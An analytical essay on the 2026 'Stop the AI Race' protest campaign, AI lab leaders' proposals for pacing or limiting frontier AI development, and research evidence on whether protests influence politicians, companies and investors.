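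A conditional pledge would not bind Anthropic while any other major lab, including Chinese ones, carried on, so infeasibility and the worry about authoritarian states are weak reasons to refuse it. A better reason is that even a pause that worked perfectly would delay benefits such as cures. Amodei has written that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The marchers could answer that people have barely begun to use the models they already have, and that Amodei himself values an extra year or two for alignment. This leaves a disagreement about whether labs can use that time well while still training stronger models.

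The chief executive's promise in brackets that "we would stop" requires nothing of other labs, but it depends on a change in Anthropic's own beliefs. Outsiders couldn't check whether that change had happened, and a company with shareholders and a lead to protect would have strong reasons not to notice it.

Critics also attacked the plan from the right. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) wrote for the conservative National Review that Amodei's proposals had met with a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape the rules in its own favour. Sacks, who opposed a slowdown, and Karpf, who distrusted the industry, both objected to Amodei writing the rules for his competitors.

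In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, rather than how fast AI advances. They reasoned that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond people's control if it was vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Labs would first have to show adequate safeguards at each step, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

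*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the post, in which Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". Unlike most of OpenAI's earlier statements on the subject, the post comes from the chief executive and describes itself as a commitment, the word the marchers had been waiting for. But it commits OpenAI only to avoiding a loss of human control, so the company can keep training as long as it believes it is doing that.

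The scheme would be much closer to a pause if the labs filled in the details. If they agreed on a limit, a lab that reached it without being able to show that its safeguards worked would have to stop training stronger models until it could. That would settle what starts and ends a pause, which the marchers' sentence leaves open. OpenAI wanted the first check to be about how well people could monitor a model, but the proposal doesn't specify the threshold or how a lab would pass the check.

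Pachocki had suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on progress would set a minimum perplexity. The labs might agree, for instance, that none of them would go below 6 until they could all pass a monitoring test. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 2.1 for a perplexity of 8 and 1.8 for 6.

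Anthropic replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures, as Pachocki had done for OpenAI in November. Labs rarely reveal such figures, which rivals can use to judge how fast a lab is progressing. The exchange was therefore a small start on the information-sharing that Jack Clark had said a slowdown would need.

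Kaplan doubted that a limit on loss would work. Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't capture the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for doing things such as solving science problems and writing code. He argued that a limit on loss would therefore miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push labs towards more reinforcement learning. These objections are sound, but they apply only to loss as a measure, and Kaplan made no promise about what Anthropic would do if the two companies found a better one.

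### How far pacing is from a pause

Anthropic's 14-day wait would slow a lab much less than the pause the marchers wanted. A hypothetical lab might normally finish a stronger model every 120 days, or about 3 a year. If it could do no work on the next model during a waiting period, a 14-day wait would stretch each cycle to 134 days and reduce output to about 2.7 models a year. A wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce it to between 1.7 and 2, and under the marchers' pause the lab would finish none.

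The effect of a wait would be smaller than this, because researchers could keep working on the next model using older ones. Pacing might still be very valuable if the lab used the time for safety work. It is also more practical than a pause because a lab can begin today without knowing what anyone else is doing, as Anthropic did. But a lab that slows down by a tenth is still heading for the systems that the marchers fear, and its delay in reaching them would grow by a few weeks each year.

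A company's small steps also don't show that it would agree to the halt in the pledge, which would last as long as the other labs kept to it. The steps OpenAI and Anthropic took lasted two and six weeks, short enough to leave their places in the race more or less intact. The three chief executives were no more committed to the pledged halt in December than on the day of the march. Amodei's language had moved away from it, since Anthropic's June essay had at least included an expectation that the company would slow down or temporarily pause.

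### The campaign's later protests

Meanwhile, Stop the AI Race was changing its demand. It marched again in San Francisco on September 17, five days after the three chief executives had expressed support for a slowdown. KTVU, a local television station, counted about two dozen people, perhaps a tenth of the July crowd. The drop may be partly because the September march was on a Thursday and the July march was on a Saturday.

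The marchers now wanted San Francisco to declare an AI emergency. A year earlier, Mikhail Samin had suggested going through the federal government. A city has no authority over labs elsewhere, and I doubt it could stop a training run even at a company based there. A declaration would mainly have been a way to get attention.

In October the campaign joined the larger alliance behind "Freeze AI Now". That was the slogan of a rally that month and of the walkout that Irreplaceable promoted. Taken literally, it asks each company to pause even if its rivals carry on. A chief executive could have met the July demand by publishing one sentence, but would have to halt work to meet this one.

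The November 14 march also had wider demands than the July march, whose demand was a single sentence. The longer list fits Alex McCoy's case for a broad movement better than Sloan's reason for marching, but it also makes it easier for a company to agree with some demands and ignore the rest.

The campaign began to broaden its demands in September, just after the heads of the three companies had endorsed a coordinated slowdown. Protesters who still wanted the pledge could have gathered outside the companies' offices and asked each of them to add it to that endorsement. By the end of November, Amodei had called pausing undesirable, and OpenAI was asking other labs for a commitment it had designed itself.

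## Can a march of a few hundred people change what companies do?

Michaël Trazzi first set out to persuade chief executives, and he aimed his hunger strike at one of them, Demis Hassabis. By July 2026 he also wanted to make the issue more important politically, so that people in government would have a reason to deal with it.

Crowd size matters more for influencing politicians than for persuading Hassabis. Politicians want to know how many voters agree with the marchers. To persuade Hassabis, the campaign needs a hearing and a good argument, and 250 marchers don't make the argument much better than 25 would. A march could also work through the press, employees, customers or investors. Researchers have measured several of these effects, though in protests for other causes and often with much bigger crowds.

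### Rain on the Tea Party

It is hard to tell what a protest achieves, because a popular cause tends to draw large crowds and win elections whether or not the crowds helped. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) got around this problem by using the weather. On April 15, 2009, the day American tax returns are due, the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies in 542 counties, with between 440,000 and 810,000 people in total. It rained on some of the rallies. After allowing for how likely rain was in each place, the study could treat that day's rain as unrelated to local politics. If dry counties later behaved differently from similar wet ones, the rallies were the likely reason.

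Rain cut turnout by about half. A year and a half later, people in dry districts were about 6 percentage points more likely to support the Tea Party strongly. On average, 12% of people did. In the 2010 House elections, the Republican share of the vote was about 1.6 points higher in dry counties. If turnout explains the whole difference, each extra protester brought about 12 more Republican votes. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from roughly 4 votes to 21, but even 4 would mean that protesters influenced people who had stayed at home.

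Representatives from dry districts also voted more conservatively. The American Conservative Union scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 on 24 votes a year, so each vote is worth about 4 points. These representatives scored 2 to 3 points higher in 2009 and 3 to 4 points higher in 2010, when the difference was close to one extra conservative vote out of 24.

When a rally was rained out, local newspapers published about 20% to 25% fewer articles about the Tea Party that week, but the gap mostly disappeared afterwards and returned only around a few later events, such as the next year's Tax Day rallies.

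Madestam and colleagues think it more likely that people met at the rallies and kept organising than that the rallies worked mainly by showing politicians what voters already thought. Counties where it stayed dry had about 13% more local organisers the following year, and their 2010 rallies were roughly twice as large as they would otherwise have been. If the rallies had mainly informed politicians, the effect of rain on a single day should have faded as better information arrived, but it didn't.

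This is the best evidence that a protest can change politics, but the figure of 12 votes may overstate the effect of crowd size. A sunny rally may also look better on television and leave people in a better mood, which could win votes even if the crowd were no larger.

The San Francisco march was much smaller relative to the local population: a crowd of 250 is about 0.03% of the city, compared with an average of 0.16% across the counties in the study. At 12 votes per marcher, 250 people would be worth 3,000 votes. But the Tea Party had candidates to vote for and an election 19 months away, while the marchers wanted a conditional pledge from companies, which is not something people can vote for. The study compared protests in rainy and dry places, and that method can't be applied to a single march on a clear day in a city where it hardly ever rains in July.

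### Customers and investors

Companies need customers and capital, and *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (Soule, 2021) argues that protests can substantially reduce their sales, profits and share prices. Sales fell by 4.7% after the campaigns against sweatshops in the 1990s, and the clothing company Fruit of the Loom lost $50 million in sales during a 2009 boycott over its closure of a factory in Honduras. Shoppers could easily switch clothing brands, and ChatGPT's customers can switch chatbots almost as easily, which is what QuitGPT wants them to do. But the July march was not a boycott, and customers who move from one lab to another do nothing to slow the race between them.

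Soule and a colleague had earlier examined 342 protests against American companies that the *New York Times* reported between 1962 and 1990. They used how each company's shares usually moved with the stock market to predict how they would have moved around the date of the protest. If a company's shares normally rose and fell as much as the market, but rose only 1% when the market rose 2%, the "abnormal return" was minus 1%.

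From 20 trading days before a protest to 5 days after it, shares did about 1% worse than predicted. The gap fell to 0.4% when the researchers left out companies that had other major news at the time, such as a merger or a lawsuit. Either gap could amount to a lot of money for a large company, but it wouldn't force the company to abandon its main business.

Other results are more encouraging for a small campaign. Neither the size of the crowd nor the number of groups involved clearly affected the share price, but each additional paragraph of newspaper coverage went with a further fall of about a tenth of a percentage point. Protests about workers lowered the price by roughly 4 points more than protests about other subjects, and protests about consumers by roughly 5.5 points more. A protest by fifty people about wages that gets a long article in the *Times* might therefore worry investors more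 than a protest by a thousand people about something else that gets a short one. But a national newspaper had covered every protest in the data, and the July march got mostly local and specialist coverage.

Investors can't have put much pressure on the three companies in July. OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet sold shares to the public, and Google was constantly in the news already. In this study, share prices fell less at companies that were already getting a lot of coverage. Even a real effect on Google's shares would be impossible to detect, because abnormal returns varied so much between protests, with a standard deviation of almost 9 points, that a 1% fall at a single company would look like an ordinary month.

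Anthropic's shares now trade, so protests could affect their price. I doubt this would help the campaign much. A company can often settle a wage dispute for less than the dispute is costing it, but a long pause would probably cost Anthropic's shareholders far more than marches would.

### What the public thinks

Public opinion seems to favour the marchers. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which AI's net rating among voters (positive views minus negative ones) was lower than that of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The article also says that the vast majority of Americans don't want AI to continue on its current path.

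But people who dislike AI don't necessarily want a pause. A majority that wants AI to change course could include people who want safety tests, protection for their jobs, no data centre near their town, or a total ban. People might also answer differently if a question mentioned China or said that existing chatbots would stay in use. Pollsters could help the campaign by asking people whether they support its actual demand, including the condition, and then whether they would still support it if it delayed new medicines.

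In its 2025 poll, Seismic found that extinction ranks low among the public's worries, which is awkward for a march whose organisers fear it most. People who worry mainly about losing their jobs may still support the demand for a pause. But the ranking suggests that politicians who respond to public anger about AI will probably start with jobs, children or data centres, which they can address without stopping anyone from training a model.

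Protesters can also change how people see other protesters. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants first read about a group whose aims and tactics were either moderate or radical. In the animal rights version, the radical tactics included blocking traffic, throwing blood on meat lorries and sometimes advocating violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

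Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them but increased support for the moderate group. In the climate experiment, the moderate group's average support was 73.2 among people who had read about radical tactics and 69.3 among those who had read about peaceful ones, a small difference of about a seventh of a standard deviation. People who had read about radical tactics were also somewhat more willing to attend an event or sign a petition for the moderate group. Simpson and colleagues attribute the increase to a contrast effect, in which the moderate group seems more reasonable because people have just read about something worse.

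Radical aims had no such clear effect on support. On this evidence, Stop AI's call for a permanent ban would not by itself win support for the July coalition's conditional pledge, although a common argument for including groups with extreme demands is that they make other groups' demands look sensible.

The experiments are also no reason to think that the attack on Sam Altman's home helped the marchers. Participants read about two separate groups within minutes, and Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that this may make them more likely to contrast the groups. Outside an experiment, opponents can deliberately link a peaceful group to a violent person, and the suspect in the attack had posted in PauseAI's chat server.

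### The 3.5% figure

Activists often say that a movement wins once 3.5% of the population joins it. The figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, and one organiser said in Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) that it had become "kind of a golden rule". If the rule applied to this march, organisers would need about 12 million people across the United States, or about 29,000 in San Francisco. The July crowd was less than 1% of the San Francisco figure.

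But the 3.5% figure describes campaigns to overthrow a national leader or create an independent territory, not campaigns against companies. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 such campaigns between 1900 and 2006, according to the Center for American Progress. The figure is the share of the population that took part in a campaign's largest event. Researchers call these campaigns "maximalist", and the data exclude ordinary attempts to win the next election, according to Convergence.

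Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, says the figure describes past movements and is not necessarily a prescription for future ones. In Bahrain, a nonviolent movement that began in 2011 failed even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Most successful nonviolent mass movements never reached 3.5%. Chenoweth also thinks that organisation, momentum and strategy probably matter as much as size and often come before it, so a movement that reaches 3.5% has usually done many other things right.

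A government can fall in a week if its officials and soldiers stop obeying it. OpenAI doesn't need San Franciscans to obey it, and the marchers weren't trying to overthrow it. Direct Action Everywhere, an animal rights group, had relied heavily on Chenoweth's research despite a similar problem. It came to admit that its own cause was closer to civil rights or women's suffrage, and that Chenoweth had deliberately left such reform movements out.

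The rule could instead be applied to a company's staff, whose obedience a lab does need. For Anthropic, 3.5% of the workforce is about 195 people. Almost three times that number signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter on its first day, and the company still didn't promise to pause. This isn't a fair test of what employees could do, because signing a letter that their employer has endorsed is very different from refusing to work. But it does show that the percentage means little unless we know what those people are prepared to do.

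### What turnout can hide

In February 2003 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci climbed to a high point at the end of an antiwar march in New York. People filled First Avenue as far as she could see. Nearly 600 cities had protests around that time. President George W. Bush said he wasn't going to "decide policy based upon a focus group", and invaded Iraq a month later.

Tufekci, in *Twitter and Tear Gas*, concludes that people in power judge a protest by what the movement could do next rather than by its headcount. She compares a protest to the high leap a gazelle sometimes makes in full view of a lion. The leap is a useful signal because only a strong animal can do it, and a strong animal can probably outrun the lion. If springs on their hooves let weak gazelles leap as high, lions would learn to ignore the leaping.

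Organisers of the 1963 March on Washington began nine months ahead, without email or mobile phones, and bringing a quarter of a million people to the capital that way showed that they could do other difficult things. A crowd of the same size that gathers through social media in a few weeks is weaker evidence of that ability, because digital tools make it easier to assemble. WGBH's *The Potential and Possible Pitfalls of Modern Protests* (2017) gives examples of what the slower kind of organising makes possible, such as getting people to vote, raising money for candidates and running boycotts.

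Tufekci looks for three abilities in a movement: getting its own version of the story heard, disrupting normal business, and threatening politicians and institutions with consequences. The July march did best on the first, since its demand was short enough for outsiders to repeat accurately. It disrupted almost nothing, because the marchers walked on a Saturday with a police escort, and labs can keep training models during a protest outside. The marchers also had no candidates to support. Their most plausible threat to the companies was that employees might stop cooperating, but employees are not known to have marched in any number.

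By Tufekci's reasoning, the hunger strikes were in one way a stronger signal than the march, because very few people would go more than two weeks without food for something they only half believed. But a fast mostly shows that the person fasting is sincere, and Anthropic had little reason to fear that thousands of others would join.

Her warning is mainly about huge crowds with little organisation behind them, whereas the marchers' weakness was their small number. They had a fair amount of organisation for 250 people. Most of the crowd in March had known one another, and by July 13 groups had agreed on a demand.

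Some campaigners argue that small protests help a movement prepare to respond to a shock. They point out that after the Fukushima nuclear accident, mass protests broke out in Germany, which already had a strong environmental movement, while there were hardly any in some other countries. Sceptics reply that big protests are often big from the start. They remember crowds protesting against internet regulation, and against a new railway station in Stuttgart, without many months of small demonstrations first.

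The break-in at Hugging Face was a fairly good test of the preparation theory because it gave the campaign a chance to grow. The campaign's September march drew only about two dozen people, which doesn't support the theory. But the weekday timing must have hurt turnout, and a break-in at a software platform frightens people less than a reactor accident, so the theory may still prove right after a worse incident.

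### Did the march move a company?

A claim that the march influenced OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind would need evidence that someone at one of those companies acted differently because of it.

| Evidence | How much it would prove | What had come to light by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal messages that discuss the march before a decision | A great deal | None |
| An executive says the protest affected a decision | A good deal, though executives may flatter their critics | None |
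| Employees say the march led them to act | Something, especially if many said so independently | The employees' letter appeared 17 days later, but nothing connects the two |
| A company adopts the campaign's own condition | Something, because the condition is distinctive | No company did so after the march |
| Contact between the organisers and an executive | Only that the demand reached that executive | Trazzi reports exchanges with one chief executive |

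Trazzi's report is the most direct evidence on the list, but it is weak. Trazzi has the most interest in showing that the campaign works, and even if the report is accurate, a chief executive can talk politely to a protester without changing his plans. The exchanges do make it more plausible that the campaign could reach the people it was trying to persuade, which was Trazzi's first aim.

Soule sorts companies' responses to protest into concrete concessions, symbolic concessions and symbolic gestures. OpenAI's two-week halt and Anthropic's six-week delay were concrete, but calling them concessions would require evidence that the companies were yielding to the protesters, and there are better explanations for both.

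The break-in explains the most, since Altman and Amodei both cited it. Pachocki's doubts about monitoring were a separate technical reason. The companies' employees were also asking for ways to slow down, and a chief executive has more to fear from hundreds of his staff than from as many strangers. The labs may also have wanted rules that suited them, as their critics on the left and right suspected. All three companies had already spoken favourably of slowing down before July 11, so the march can't have caused those statements.

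Some invented numbers show how little the autumn's statements can tell us. Suppose you thought in July that there was a 5% chance the march would influence the companies. Suppose also that, after the break-in, the chief executives had a 90% chance of calling for a slowdown without any influence from the march, and a 95% chance with it. When they do call for one, you should raise your estimate from 5% to

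(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 5.3%.

The companies talked about pacing, and Amodei rejected a pause outright. These statements barely change the estimate because they were nearly as likely without the campaign. If an executive had repeated the conditional pledge, that would have been far more informative, since it would be hard to explain without the campaign.

OpenAI's halt, the employees' letter, the September calls for a slowdown and Anthropic's delay would all very probably have happened without the march, so nobody can credit it with any of them. The available evidence doesn't rule out that the march had some influence on them.

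The wider campaign has a slightly better claim to have influenced one earlier event. At Davos, Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Hassabis almost the same question that Trazzi had fasted over. She may have thought of it herself, since it's an obvious question to ask someone who says he is trapped in a race. But if the hunger strike helped to spread the question, that would be a real achievement for a few men, and it wouldn't have depended on the size of a crowd.

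A narrower campaign in London has a more plausible claim to success. In June 2025, about 60 people joined a PauseAI protest outside Google DeepMind because the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without honouring earlier safety commitments. More than 60 British politicians then signed an open letter that PauseAI's British branch published in August. Google had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release, but a couple of months after the letter it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Google may have planned this anyway. Still, the protesters were asking for something Google had already promised and could easily do without waiting for its rivals, and members of parliament were asking for it too.
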